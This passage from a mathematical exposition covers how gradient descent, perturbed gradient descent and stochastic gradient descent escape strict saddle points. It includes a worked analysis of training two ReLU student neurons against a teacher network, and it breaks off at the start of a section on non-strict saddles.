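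Finite steps also change the behavior along directions of upward curvature. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is negative, so the coordinate overshoots zero at each step while shrinking. If ηλ is above 2, the coordinate switches sign and grows at each step. Gradient descent with large steps can therefore leave a critical point along a direction in which the loss curves upward, which gradient flow never does.

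### The cone argument with steps

The cone argument carries over almost word for word. With A(u) = H + E as before, one step gives uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − ηHuₖ − ηEuₖ, and ‖Euₖ‖ ≤ ε‖uₖ‖ inside the ball. The unstable component therefore satisfies

‖pₖ₊₁‖ ≥ (1 + ηγ)‖pₖ‖ − ηε‖uₖ‖.

If η ≤ 2/ℓ, where ℓ bounds the size of every Hessian eigenvalue, the multipliers on the remaining directions lie between −1 and 1, so

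‖qₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖qₖ‖ + ηε‖uₖ‖.

In the cone, ‖uₖ‖ ≤ √2‖pₖ‖ and ‖qₖ‖ ≤ ‖pₖ‖. Each step therefore multiplies ‖pₖ‖ by at least 1 + η(γ − √2ε), while ‖qₖ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 + √2ηε)‖pₖ‖. Gradient descent stays in the cone if ε ≤ γ/(2√2), which is the flow's condition with equality allowed. This condition doesn't depend on the step size η, which affects only the number of steps before the exit. That number is at most ⌈log(r/‖p₀‖)/log(1 + η(γ − √2ε))⌉ + 1.

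### Which step sizes avoid saddles

The proof that almost no starting point converges to a strict saddle had a local part and a global part. The local part compares two trajectories that stay near the saddle, and it extends to finite steps in the same way as the cone argument. The global part follows trajectories backwards from the ball to their starting points. This was easy for gradient flow, because the flow can be run backwards.

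A step of gradient descent is the map g(x) = x − η∇f(x), which is not always invertible. Its Jacobian is I − η∇²f(x), with eigenvalues 1 − ηλ, where λ ranges over the eigenvalues of the Hessian at x. If η < 1/ℓ, these are all positive. The map is also one-to-one, because if g(x) = g(y) for distinct x and y, then x − y = η(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)), which is impossible because the right side is shorter than the left. This is why the 2016 theorem required η < 1/ℓ. If η = 1/λ for some λ, the derivative of g at x is zero along the corresponding eigenvector, and g may map a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume.

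Musat and Boumal construct a loss for which this happens. The loss equals ½(x² − y²) within distance 1 of the origin and ½(x² + y²) beyond distance 2, with a smooth transition in between. The origin is a strict saddle. With η = 1, every point beyond distance 2 moves to the origin in one step and stays there. With η = 0.99, the point (3, 1) moves to (0.03, 0.01). The second coordinate then nearly doubles at every step, and gradient descent leaves the unit disc seven steps later.

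So the bad behaviour depends on an exact coincidence between the step size and the curvature, and Musat and Boumal prove that this almost never occurs. Instead of invertibility, they require only that the preimage of every measure-zero set (the points that g sends into it) also has measure zero. This is the Luzin N⁻¹ property. It is enough for the global part of the proof, which only needs repeated preimages of the centre-stable set to have measure zero.

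A continuously differentiable map has this property exactly when its matrix of derivatives is invertible at almost every point. Invertibility at almost every point is sufficient because the map has a smooth local inverse around each point where the matrix is invertible, and this inverse sends sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero. Countably many such neighbourhoods cover all these points, and the remaining points have measure zero by assumption.

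It remains to check that g has the property for almost every η. For a fixed x, the determinant of I − η∇²f(x) is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it vanishes for at most d values of η. The set of pairs (x, η) for which the matrix is singular therefore meets each line of constant x in finitely many points. By Fubini's theorem, this set has measure zero, and for almost every η the set of x where the matrix is singular also has measure zero. Hence, for any twice continuously differentiable loss and almost every step size, the set of starts from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has measure zero. The loss need not have a bounded Hessian or fall at every step. With large steps, however, gradient descent may not converge at all, in which case the theorem holds trivially.

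The local part of the proof also had to be changed, because the textbook centre-stable manifold theorem assumes that the update is invertible near the saddle. Musat and Boumal replace it with a 1977 version that does not require this.

### Line search and shrinking steps

In practice the step size often changes during a run. A backtracking line search starts each step with a trial size η = η₀ and multiplies η by a fixed factor below 1 until the loss falls by at least a set fraction of η‖∇f‖². The accepted size depends on the current point and can jump when the point moves slightly, so the update map is discontinuous and the usual theorems do not apply.

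Musat and Boumal modify the line search so that, when the gradient is smaller than a chosen threshold, the next search starts from the last accepted step size instead of η₀. If the iterates converge, the gradient eventually stays below the threshold, so from then on the step size can only fall, and it settles at a fixed value. After that, the method is ordinary gradient descent and the local argument applies. Extending the argument back to the starting point requires considering every step size the search might have accepted, but these are all η₀ times powers of a fixed factor, so there are only countably many. For almost every η₀, all the corresponding maps have the Luzin property, and a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. The theorem therefore holds for almost every η₀, however large, without a bound on the Hessian.

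Schedules that shrink the step size towards zero cause a different problem. The multiplier 1 + ηₖγ tends to 1, so the unstable component no longer grows by at least a fixed factor above 1 at every step, as earlier versions of the centre-stable theorem for changing maps assume. The total growth over many steps is the product of the multipliers, roughly e^(γ(η₀ + η₁ + …)), which is unbounded only if the step sizes add up to infinity. A 2019 proof of avoidance covered steps that shrink no faster than 1/k, but it assumed isolated saddles and small steps. In 2026, Muşat and Boumal removed both assumptions for any schedule fixed in advance whose steps satisfy a condition of this kind, so the early steps can be large.

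Avoidance under a shrinking schedule can be extremely slow. The next table counts the steps in which an unstable component grows from 0.001 to 0.3 on a quadratic saddle:

| Escape rate γ | Constant step 0.1 | Step 1/k at the kth step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 299 |
| 0.5 | 117 | about 70,700 |
| 0.1 | 574 | about 4 × 10²⁴ |

With steps 1/k, the component grows like k^γ instead of exponentially. The avoidance theorem covers every entry in the table equally.

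### Following the Hessian's eigenvectors

Dixit and colleagues ask how many steps gradient descent needs to leave a ball of radius r when it starts on the boundary. They give two answers, both of order log(1/r).

The simpler one bounds the change in the Hessian by its norm and leads to the threshold on the unstable component already described. For one unstable direction and any number θ between 0 and 1, if ‖p₀‖ ≥ ρr²/(2γ(1 − θ)), then p grows by a factor of at least 1 + θηγ per step, and gradient descent leaves within about

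log(2γ(1 − θ)/(ρr)) / log(1 + θηγ)

steps. This bound treats the error as if it always pushed p back as hard as possible.

The finer analysis tracks the effect of the error. At a small displacement u, the Hessian is H plus a correction that is proportional to ‖u‖ and depends on the direction of u. Perturbation theory gives the effect of this correction on each eigenvalue and eigenvector. The eigenvector vᵢ tilts towards vⱼ by an amount proportional to 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ), so eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues mix easily. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the displacement by a fixed matrix plus a small correction that changes from step to step. After K steps, the displacement is the initial displacement multiplied by K such matrices. These matrices do not commute, so Dixit and colleagues expand the product and keep only the terms that contain at most one correction. This is accurate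 while Kr is small, as it is when K is of order log(1/r). They know the coefficients only to within intervals, so many trajectories are possible. To bound the exit time, they use the smallest distance from the saddle that any of these trajectories could have at each step.

With η = 1/ℓ, and to leading order in r, the result is

K ≲ log(C g/(ρrd)) / (2 log(2/(1 + γ/ℓ))), where C = 4 log(2/(1 + γ/ℓ)).

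The squared share of the unstable component, ‖p₀‖²/r², must exceed ρℓdr/(g(ℓ + γ)), where d is the dimension, g is the smallest gap between distinct eigenvalues of H, and γ is the smallest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

The finer analysis gives a formula for the path inside the ball, shows the effect of the dimension, the conditioning and the eigenvalue gap, and covers trajectories on which p shrinks before it grows. It also needs more assumptions. The loss must be real-analytic near the saddle, which excludes saddles at the kinks of a ReLU network. No eigenvalue may be close to zero, and the eigenvalues must fall into groups with clear gaps between them. The bound applies to the approximate trajectory, but a later paper by the same group shows that the relative error is at most of order r^(3/2) log²(1/r).

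The condition on p₀ is necessary but can be far from sufficient, as a quadratic saddle shows. If γ/ℓ = 0.1 and r is a millionth of g/(ρd), the bound is 12 steps. In 12 steps the unstable component grows by a factor of 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1, so gradient descent can leave within the bound only if that component makes up at least about a third of the initial displacement. The simpler analysis covers much smaller components, of order r² instead of r^(3/2), and its bound is exact.

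### Perturbed gradient descent

None of these results helps when a trajectory arrives at a saddle with a tiny unstable component, as in the exponential-time construction of Du and colleagues. Random noise does. The best-known method of this kind is perturbed gradient descent, from *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, which adds a kick only when progress has stalled. Its settings are a step size η, a kick radius s, a gradient threshold and a waiting time. Every iteration has two parts:

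1. If the gradient is no longer than the threshold, and the last kick was more than the waiting time ago, add to x a random vector drawn uniformly from the ball of radius s.
2. Replace x by x − η∇f(x).

A random kick of radius s makes a very small unstable component unlikely, whatever its size before the kick. In d dimensions, the kick's component along any given direction has a typical size of s/√d, and its probability density is at most about 0.4√d/s. The probability that the unstable component is smaller than a after the kick is therefore at most about 0.8a√d/s. In the chain of saddles with γ = 1 from the exponential-time construction, the escaping coordinate reached the fifth saddle with size 10⁻⁸¹ and needed 186 units of time to grow back. In five dimensions, a kick of radius 0.001 typically resets it to about 0.0004, which cuts the wait to about 8 at this saddle and every later one.

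For a loss that is not quadratic, the two-trajectory argument gives the same floor. Let the Hessian at some point have one negative eigenvalue, −γ, and take a ball around that point whose radius r is small compared with γ/ρ. Two starts in the ball that differ only along the escaping direction, and that both stay until time t, began no more than 2re^(−(γ − √2ρr)t) apart. The starts that stay until time t therefore form a very thin layer, and the share of the kick ball that this layer can fill is at most about

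0.8 (r√d/s) e^(−(γ − √2ρr)t).

This is the same tail estimate as for random starts, but it now applies at every saddle. If δ is the probability of failure, setting the expression equal to δ gives a waiting time that grows only logarithmically with d and 1/δ. For r = 0.3, s = 0.003, d = 1,000,000 and δ = 1%, the wait is about 16/γ.

To turn this into a bound for the whole run, we need a target. From here on, let ε be the accuracy we want. An ε-second-order stationary point is a point where ‖∇f‖ ≤ ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε). When every saddle is strict and ε is small enough, such points lie near local minima. Each iteration away from such a point lowers the loss on average by a definite amount:

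- If the gradient is longer than ε, one step with η = 1/ℓ lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2ℓ).
- If the gradient is short but the Hessian has an eigenvalue below −√(ρε), a kick leads to an escape. The relevant radius is about γ/ρ = √(ε/ρ), and the time is about 1/√(ρε) times a logarithm. A trajectory of gradient flow that covers a distance D in time t lowers the loss by at least D²/t, which here is about √(ε³/ρ) divided by the logarithm. Spread over the ℓ/√(ρε) or so steps of the escape, this comes to ε²/ℓ per step, up to logarithms.

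The kick can raise the loss, but a small enough s keeps the rise below the decrease that follows, and the waiting time depends only logarithmically on s. If |f| ≤ B, the loss can fall by at most 2B in total. The number of steps is therefore about ℓB/ε² times logarithmic factors, which, apart from those factors, is the same order as gradient descent needs just to find a point with a small gradient.

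The theorem, as Du and colleagues state it, is that for ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ and suitable settings, perturbed gradient descent finds an ε-second-order stationary point with probability at least 1 − δ in

O( (ℓB/ε²) log⁴(dℓB/(ε²δ)) )

iterations. The dimension appears only inside the logarithm. If ℓB/(ε²δ) = 10¹⁰, raising d from a thousand to a billion multiplies the bound by about 4.6. Earlier guarantees for noisy gradient methods grew polynomially with d. On the function that holds up plain gradient descent for exponentially many steps, Du and colleagues prove that perturbed gradient descent comes within any chosen distance of a local minimum in polynomially many steps, with probability at least 1 − e^(−d).

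The bound relies on good settings, which depend on ℓ, ρ and B, and nobody knows these constants for a large network. Du and colleagues cite the need to tune extra settings as their reason for asking whether the kicks are necessary at all.

A perturbed method needs more iterations when it can only estimate the gradient from random samples. According to *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019), it needs about ε⁻⁴ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, when each sampled gradient is Lipschitz, and about d·ε⁻⁴ when it is not. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* reduces the power of log d in the first bound to two. Near a saddle, its algorithm uses gradients to approximate Hessian-vector products.

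### Gradient flow with constant noise

Hu and Li prove a matching result in continuous time. They add to gradient flow a random force of small strength ν that acts at every moment. Near a quadratic saddle, and with the same strength in every direction, the unstable component then follows dp = γp dt + ν dW, where W is Brownian motion. The solution is

p(t) = e^(γt) (p(0) + ν∫₀ᵗ e^(−γs) dW(s)).

The integral converges to a normal random variable with standard deviation 1/√(2γ). The noise therefore acts like a single random displacement of size ν/√(2γ) at the start, and even a trajectory that begins exactly at the saddle leaves after a time of about (1/γ) log(1/ν).

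Hu and Li build on an older theorem that makes this exact. As ν goes to zero, the exit time from a neighbourhood of the saddle, divided by log(1/ν), tends to 1/γ₁ for every starting point that would converge to the saddle without noise, where γ₁ is the largest escape rate. These trajectories leave along the fastest directions. Trajectories that would leave without noise still leave at about the same time. Hu and Li extend the estimate to a loss with finitely many saddles and show that the average time to get close to the loss value of a local minimum is at most a constant times log(1/ν).

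Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data. SGD with a small step size η resembles this noisy flow with ν = √η, so the result suggests that SGD passes all the saddles in about (1/η) log(1/η) steps. Hu and Li do not bound the error in replacing SGD with the flow. They also assume that the noise acts in every direction, which minibatch noise does not always do.

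### Minibatch noise

Most proofs that SGD avoids saddles, beginning with Pemantle's in 1990, rest on an assumption of this type. In its usual form, unit excitation, it says that there is a constant b > 0 such that at every step and for every unit vector v,

E[max(0, e · v)] ≥ b,

where e is the difference between the sampled gradient and the true one. Near a saddle, the noise then keeps pushing the weights along the unstable directions, so they cannot settle.

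Minibatch noise can fail this test in two ways. First, it spans at most n − 1 dimensions, because it is a combination of the differences between each of the n examples' gradients and their average. A network with more weights than training examples therefore has directions without any noise. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image classifiers with more than 10⁷ weights trained on about 10⁶ images. Second, the noise may vanish at the saddle. In the two-weight network, an example with input xᵢ and target yᵢ has the loss ½(abxᵢ − yᵢ)², with gradient (abxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ·(b, a). This gradient is zero at a = b = 0 for every example, so there is no noise at the strict saddle.

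In the same network, noise alone does not let SGD escape the saddle from every starting point. If SGD starts with b = −a, the gradient of every example points along the line b = −a, so SGD never leaves that line. When every product xᵢyᵢ is positive and the steps are small, each update shrinks both weights, and SGD moves toward the saddle whichever examples it draws. Any proof that does not assume unit excitation must therefore rely on a random starting point.

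Qiu and colleagues do this. They first fix the whole sequence of minibatches, which leaves a deterministic method whose update changes from step to step. In one unstable dimension it reads

pₖ₊₁ = (1 + ηₖγ)pₖ − ηₖbₖ,

where bₖ is the error of the kth minibatch gradient at the saddle. If the step sizes add up to infinity and the sum of the ηₖbₖ converges, there is exactly one value of p₀ for which p stays bounded, and any other start diverges. Different minibatches trap a different start, but each sequence traps only one. A start drawn from a density hits it with probability zero.

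In general, each minibatch also has its own Hessian at the saddle, so the updates don't share a fixed point or a set of unstable directions, both of which the earlier theorem of Muşat and Boumal requires. Qiu and colleagues remove this variation with a change of coordinates. Let Jₖ be the difference between the Hessian of the kth minibatch and H, and let Sₖ be the sum of ηᵢJᵢ over all steps i ≥ k. In the coordinates y = (I − Sₖ)u, the leading part of the update becomes I − ηₖH, the same as for full gradients. The remaining errors are small once k is large, because Sₖ tends to zero. In these coordinates, the trapped starting points lie on a Lipschitz graph over the non-negative eigenspace of H, so they have measure zero. Averaging over all minibatch sequences then shows that SGD converges to a strict saddle with probability zero.

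The same theorem covers random reshuffling, which uses every example once per pass through the data, in random order. This is how people usually train networks, but its gradient errors are neither independent nor zero on average, so the older proofs do not apply. Qiu and colleagues are the first to prove almost-sure avoidance for it. The theorem requires smooth losses near the saddle and steps small enough for each update to be invertible. The step sizes must also shrink to zero while their sum is infinite. For a finite training set, steps proportional to 1/k^a qualify when ½ < a ≤ 1.

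The condition that the steps shrink matters because SGD with a constant step size can converge to a strict saddle. Suppose two training examples have losses −2x² and 1.5x². Their average, −¼x², has a maximum at zero, which counts as a strict saddle under the definition that includes maxima. With a constant step size of 0.2, an update on the first example multiplies x by 1.8 and an update on the second multiplies it by 0.4. One update on each multiplies x by 0.72, so SGD converges to zero from every start, with probability one. Gradient descent on the average loss multiplies x by 1.1 at each step and escapes. The step size is below 1/ℓ for both examples, since 1/ℓ is 0.25 for the more sharply curved one. The product of the two multipliers exceeds 1 only for steps below 1/12, which a shrinking schedule eventually reaches.

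The theorem of Qiu and colleagues gives no rate, and no fast rate can hold without further assumptions. If every training example has the same loss, the minibatch noise is zero and SGD is plain gradient descent. With a constant step size, it takes exponentially many steps to escape the saddles of Du and colleagues' function, even though, for almost every starting point, it does not converge to a saddle. The fast guarantees need noise with a component along the escaping direction, which is either added deliberately or assumed to be there. Dixit and colleagues mention earlier work on SGD that gets a dimension-independent rate by assuming that the noise is strongly correlated with the direction of negative curvature, but they consider this assumption too restrictive for general losses.

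## A worked example: two ReLU neurons

A network of two ReLU neurons is small enough that we can follow its training from near-zero weights, past a strict saddle, to a minimum. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* analyses this case. The data come from a "teacher", a fixed network of two neurons whose weight vectors v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and meet at an angle α of at most 90°. For an input x, the teacher outputs max(0, v₁·x) + max(0, v₂·x). The "student", the network being trained, has the same form with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, so it can match the teacher exactly. The inputs have d independent standard normal coordinates, and the loss L is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the input distribution. Training follows gradient flow on this average, so there is no sampling noise.

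Gaussian inputs make the loss computable. If u and v meet at an angle θ, the average of max(0, u·x)·max(0, v·x) is ‖u‖‖v‖ l(θ), where

l(θ) = ((π − θ)cos θ + sin θ)/(2π).

This function falls from ½ at θ = 0 to 0 at θ = π. Expanding the square gives

L = ¼(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²) + ‖w₁‖‖w₂‖ l(θ₁₂) − Σᵢⱼ ‖wᵢ‖ l(θᵢⱼ) + ½ + l(α),

where θ₁₂ is the angle between the two students and, in the sum, θᵢⱼ is the angle between student i and teacher j. With both weights at zero the loss is ½ + l(α), which is 0.659 for α = 90°.

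### The critical points

We analyse the problem along two directions. The first is the bisector of v₁ and v₂. The second, the splitting direction, is perpendicular to the bisector and lies in the plane of the teachers.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* proves that every critical point with both weights nonzero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. The proof first shows that the students can occupy at most one dimension outside the teacher plane. If either student leaves the plane, neither has a component along the splitting direction. This leaves two planar problems, whose only solutions are given below. The numbers are for α = 90°.

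| Critical point | Lengths of the students | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Students equal to the teachers, in either order | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Both along the bisector | any two that sum to 1.511 | 0.089 |
| One along the bisector, one opposite to it | 1.511 and 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Both opposite to the bisector | any two that sum to 0.097 | 0.657 |
| Tilted about 29° out of the teacher plane, on opposite sides (d ≥ 3) | 0.847 each | 0.074 |

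The question had been open since Tian (2017) studied the same model in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*. Tian found the saddles in the second row and noted that there are infinitely many of them. For students in the teacher plane, Tian ruled out further critical points only when both students lie between the teachers or both lie outside, and even then assumed an inequality that was checked numerically.

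The new theorem also holds for obtuse angles up to about 127.5°, the solution of tan(α/2) = π − α/2. Above that angle, its list of critical points is incomplete. The direction that correlates best with the sum of the teachers then lies off the bisector, and two students along it with a suitable total length form another critical point. Such a point is also a strict saddle, since moving the students apart in the teacher plane lowers the loss.

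### One run from start to finish

Take α = 90° and give each student a length of 0.00001. Point w₁ exactly at v₁ and w₂ exactly at v₂, so that only the lengths are wrong. The two students are mirror images of each other in the bisector, and they remain so, which leaves only a length and an angle to track. Integrating the flow numerically gives:

| Time t | Length of each student | Angle from the bisector | Loss |
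|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 45° | 0.659 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 7° | 0.658 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.9° | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.5° | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 4.4° | 0.087 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 12° | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 24° | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 35° | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 41° | 0.004 |

The student neurons start in the right directions but almost immediately turn to the bisector. They grow together to a length of about 0.75, then separate and turn back to their initial directions. The loss falls by 0.56 in the first two units of time and by only 0.023 in the next four. This plateau occurs as the students pass the symmetric saddle, where both lie along the bisector with the same length r_s.

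### Why the students merge first

While both students are tiny, neither changes the error that the other is trained to reduce, so each moves to fit the sum of the two teachers as if it were alone. Among single neurons of a given length, the one that correlates best with this sum points along the bisector of the angle between the teachers. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* proves this for the same range of angles as the landscape theorem.

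The symmetry of the teacher explains why the difference between v₁ and v₂ has so little effect at this stage. Reflecting an input in the bisector swaps the two teacher neurons and leaves their sum unchanged. The teacher's output is therefore an even function of the input's coordinate along the splitting direction, so it has no linear correlation with that coordinate, and the lowest-order signal there is quadratic. The bisector does carry a linear signal, of size cos(α/2). If the two teacher neurons had unequal output weights c₁ and c₂, the splitting direction would also carry a linear signal, of size ½ sin(α/2)|c₁ − c₂|, so the clean division into a merging stage and a splitting stage depends on the weights being equal.

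The speed at which a student turns is inversely proportional to its length, so the turn takes a time proportional to the starting scale. In the run above, the angle shrinks from 45° to 7° within 0.001 units of time. Growth comes next. For students that lie exactly along the bisector, the lengths r₁ and r₂ satisfy

r₁' = r₂' = r_s − ½(r₁ + r₂), where r_s = ((π − α/2)cos(α/2) + sin(α/2))/π.

The sum r₁ + r₂ approaches 2r_s at rate e^(−t), and the difference r₁ − r₂ stays constant. If the weights start small and have comparable lengths, the flow therefore comes close to the symmetric saddle. The time this takes is bounded independently of the dimension and the size of the starting weights. For any chosen distance, if the starting weights are Gaussian with small enough scale, the flow comes within that distance of the saddle with probability at least 1 − 6e^(−cd), for some constant c > 0.

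### The Hessian at the symmetric saddle

At the saddle the Hessian has a simple block structure. The block that couples the two students is half the identity. The block for each single student is half the identity minus a matrix M, which comes from the teacher terms of the loss. M has eigenvalue 0 along the bisector, μ along the splitting direction and μ/2 in every direction outside the teacher plane, where

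μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(π r_s).

If both students move the same way, the coupling block adds to the single-student block and the eigenvalue is 1 minus that of M. If they move in opposite ways, the halves cancel and minus the eigenvalue of M remains. For α = 90°, r_s ≈ 0.755 and μ ≈ 0.596, which gives:

| Direction of movement | Students move together | Students move apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bisector | 1 | 0 |
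| Splitting direction | 1 − μ = 0.404 | −μ = −0.596 |
| Each of the d − 2 directions outside the teacher plane | 1 − μ/2 = 0.702 | −μ/2 = −0.298 |

In 1,000 dimensions, the Hessian at the saddle has 999 negative eigenvalues, 1,000 positive ones and one zero. Every unstable direction separates the two student weight vectors. The fastest keeps them in the plane spanned by the teacher's weight vectors, and the other 998 move them out of that plane at half the rate.

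The angle between the teachers sets both the speed of escape and what there is to gain:

| α | r_s | Splitting rate μ | Loss at the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.968 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| 60° | 0.881 | 0.361 | 0.029 |
| 90° | 0.755 | 0.596 | 0.089 |

Two teacher neurons 30° apart are nearly the same, so the merged students fit them well, and gradient flow takes about three and a half times as long to grow a given split between the students as it does when the teachers are 90° apart.

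### How long the split takes

The exit-time law for a quadratic saddle would need the size of the split when the flow arrives at the saddle. That size is not the initial one, because the split grows on the way. Let R be the common length of the students and a the distance between them along the splitting direction. While a is small compared with R,

a' ≈ μ(r_s/R)a.

When R is small, the split a grows at a rate far above μ. Early on R ≈ r_s t, so a grows in proportion to R^μ. If a starts at a₀ and the students start with average length r₀, the split is of order a₀/r₀^μ when the students reach the saddle. From there it grows at rate μ.

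The escape theorem of *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* makes this precise. Let T be the time at which the students' combined distance from the bisector axis first reaches a small fixed number ε. Then

T = (1/μ) log(1/a₀) − log(1/r₀), up to an error of at most K,

where K depends on α, on ε and on a constant C in the hypotheses, but not on d. The theorem assumes that:

- the students' initial lengths differ by at most a factor C;
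- both students have a positive component along the bisector, and they lie on opposite sides of it in the splitting direction;
- the split is not unusually small, meaning a₀ ≥ r₀/(C√d);
- the start is small enough that r₀√d and r₀√d(1 + log(√d/r₀) + log d) both lie below a constant smaller than 1.

Now draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The split then has size about σ and the students have length about σ√d. Substituting gives

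T = (1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a bounded error. For σ = 10⁻⁴ and α = 90°, the first term is 6.2. Going from d = 10 to d = 1,000 adds ½ log 100 ≈ 2.3 units of time.

The coefficient of log d comes from the growth of the students before they reach the saddle. Adding dimensions at fixed σ makes the students initially longer without making the initial split smaller, so they have less growing to do while the split amplifies fastest. With d = 10 the split grows by a factor of about 120 before the students reach full length, and with d = 1,000 by about 30. Making up this factor of 4 at rate 0.596 takes the same 2.3 units of time.

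The term −log(1/r₀) also shortens the delay caused by a small start. In the run shown in the table, dividing the initial lengths by ten delays the split by 1.6 units of time, whereas the exit-time law alone, with the initial split as δ, would give a delay of 3.9.

### What the hypotheses exclude

The sign conditions are the most restrictive for random starts. Two student neurons with independent Gaussian weights both make an acute angle with the bisector with probability ¼, and lie on opposite sides of it with probability ½, so at most one start in eight qualifies. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* lists as an open problem an escape-time bound that holds with high probability from a random start.

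The upper limit on the starting scale keeps the components along the slower unstable directions small relative to the split in the teacher plane. Together these components begin about √d times larger than the planar split, but they grow at half its rate. When the planar split reaches ε, it has grown by a factor of ε/σ and the others by the square root of that, so their size relative to it is about √(σd/ε). With σ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.1, this ratio is 0.1 for d = 10 and 1 for d = 1,000, so at d = 1,000 the students leave the saddle about as much out of the teacher plane as within it. The theorem's last hypothesis excludes d = 1,000 at this σ, because its left side is 1.7, compared with 0.013 for d = 10.

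If the flow left the symmetric saddle mostly out of the plane, it could descend to one of the tilted saddles in the last row of the first table, which have a lower loss (0.074), and stall again. A separate theorem excludes this for some starts. Suppose the students begin on opposite sides of the bisector, and no out-of-plane coordinate of a student exceeds a fixed multiple of its splitting coordinate. The same bound then holds for the differences between the students throughout training, and the flow stays at least a fixed distance from every tilted saddle. This happens because the teachers push directly on the splitting coordinates, whereas out-of-plane coordinates can only grow or shrink from their initial values.

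### The simulations

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* simulates training from random Gaussian starts with σ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.1, for several angles α and a range of dimensions d, with five starts per point. The time T that the students take to split and escape the saddle grows almost linearly with log d, with fitted slopes of about 0.48 to 0.55, compared with the predicted ½. The time from the escape until the students are within 0.05 of a global minimum barely changes with d.

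Each point averages only five starts. On a quadratic saddle with rate 0.596, the exit time from a random start has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the mean of five has a standard error of about 0.8. The agreement is still useful evidence, because the theorem covers only a fraction of ordinary random starts like these.

### A line of saddles

The symmetric saddle lies on a line segment of critical points, because any two students along the bisector whose lengths sum to 2r_s compute the same function. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to movement along this segment. The cone argument still applies to a non-isolated saddle like this one.

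The escape rate varies along the segment and is lowest at the midpoint. At α = 90° it is 0.596 there, against 0.72 when the lengths are 1.01 and 0.50. Moving the students apart by equal and opposite amounts along the splitting direction has curvature −(sin(α/2)/π)(1/r₁ + 1/r₂), which, for a fixed sum of lengths, is closest to zero when the lengths are equal. At any other point, the steepest escape direction has curvature at least as negative as this formula gives. Small initialisation therefore leads the flow to the slowest saddle on the segment.

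Nothing prevents the flow from drifting along the segment during the long wait before escape, and such drift could change its escape rate. The proof of the escape theorem bounds the drift speed by a constant times the squared distance between the students and the bisector axis, so the drift is negligible until the students have almost escaped.

### The kink at zero

Averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths out the kinks of the ReLU units except where a weight vector is zero. Near w₁ = 0 the loss behaves like

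L ≈ L(0, w₂) − Ψ‖w₁‖,

where Ψ depends on the direction of w₁. The loss has the shape of a cone tip there, and Tian had already pointed out that the gradient tends to different limits along different directions. The point where both weights vanish therefore has no Hessian and is not a strict saddle. This differs from the two-weight linear network with loss ½(ab − 1)², where a small start must first escape a strict saddle at the origin. Two small ReLU students along the bisector grow at the constant speed r_s from the first instant. A small start costs time only at the next saddle, by bringing the flow close to the trapped set there.

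The kink complicates the proof that training succeeds. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* proves that for almost every initialization, at any scale, the flow converges to one of the two global minima. The avoidance theorem for strict saddles needs a twice differentiable loss, so the proof must first show that almost no trajectory reaches a point where a weight is zero. The two student weights cannot both be zero at the same time, since the sum of their lengths never falls below the smaller of its initial value and 0.097 (for α = 90°).

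When a single student dies out, the argument uses volume instead of a stable manifold. If we slow time in proportion to ‖w₁‖ and describe w₁ by its length and direction, the flow extends smoothly to ‖w₁‖ = 0, and a student that dies out must approach a fixed point there. The rescaled flow expands volume at all but two of these fixed points. The set of initializations whose trajectories stay near such points forever must have zero volume, because otherwise its volume would grow exponentially inside a bounded region. The two exceptions, where one student matches a teacher and the other vanishes pointing directly away from the second teacher, need a separate calculation.

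Once both weights stay away from zero, the proof follows the general theory, using a version of the Łojasiewicz inequality for non-smooth functions, and the landscape theorem leaves only the two global minima as possible limits. The proof gives no convergence rate. Mirror-image starts with w₁ = w₂ belong to the exceptional set because the weights never separate, and starts very close to them can take arbitrarily long to converge.

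### More than two neurons

Unlike the two-neuron network, wider networks of the same kind can have bad local minima. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied teachers with perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, which for two neurons is the case α = 90°. With 17 teacher neurons and 17 students, they ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starts. Many runs ended at a loss above zero, and the final losses clustered at a few discrete levels. At each level, a certain number of students point away from the teacher neurons they should match, and the other students have adjusted to compensate. The gradient there is zero, and no small change lowers the loss. Such minima remained after adding one student and became rare after adding two.

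Extra width does not always remove local minima with positive loss. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with three neurons and two-dimensional inputs for which such a minimum exists at every student width of three or more, with the student's output weights also free to vary. Giving both networks a linear term, which the student learns along with its other weights, removes these minima for any teacher with positive output weights and weight vectors in one plane, provided the student is at least as wide as the teacher and its output weights are non-negative.

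## Saddles without a negative Hessian eigenvalue

The escape arguments so far assume a negative Hessian eigenvalue −γ, which makes the unstable component grow at a rate proportional to its size. A non-strict saddle has no such eigenvalue, so the higher-order terms of the loss determine whether the flow escapes and how long it takes.

The simplest example is f(x) = x³. Its gradient flow is x' = −3x², with the solution

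x(t) = x(0)/(1 + 3x(0)t).

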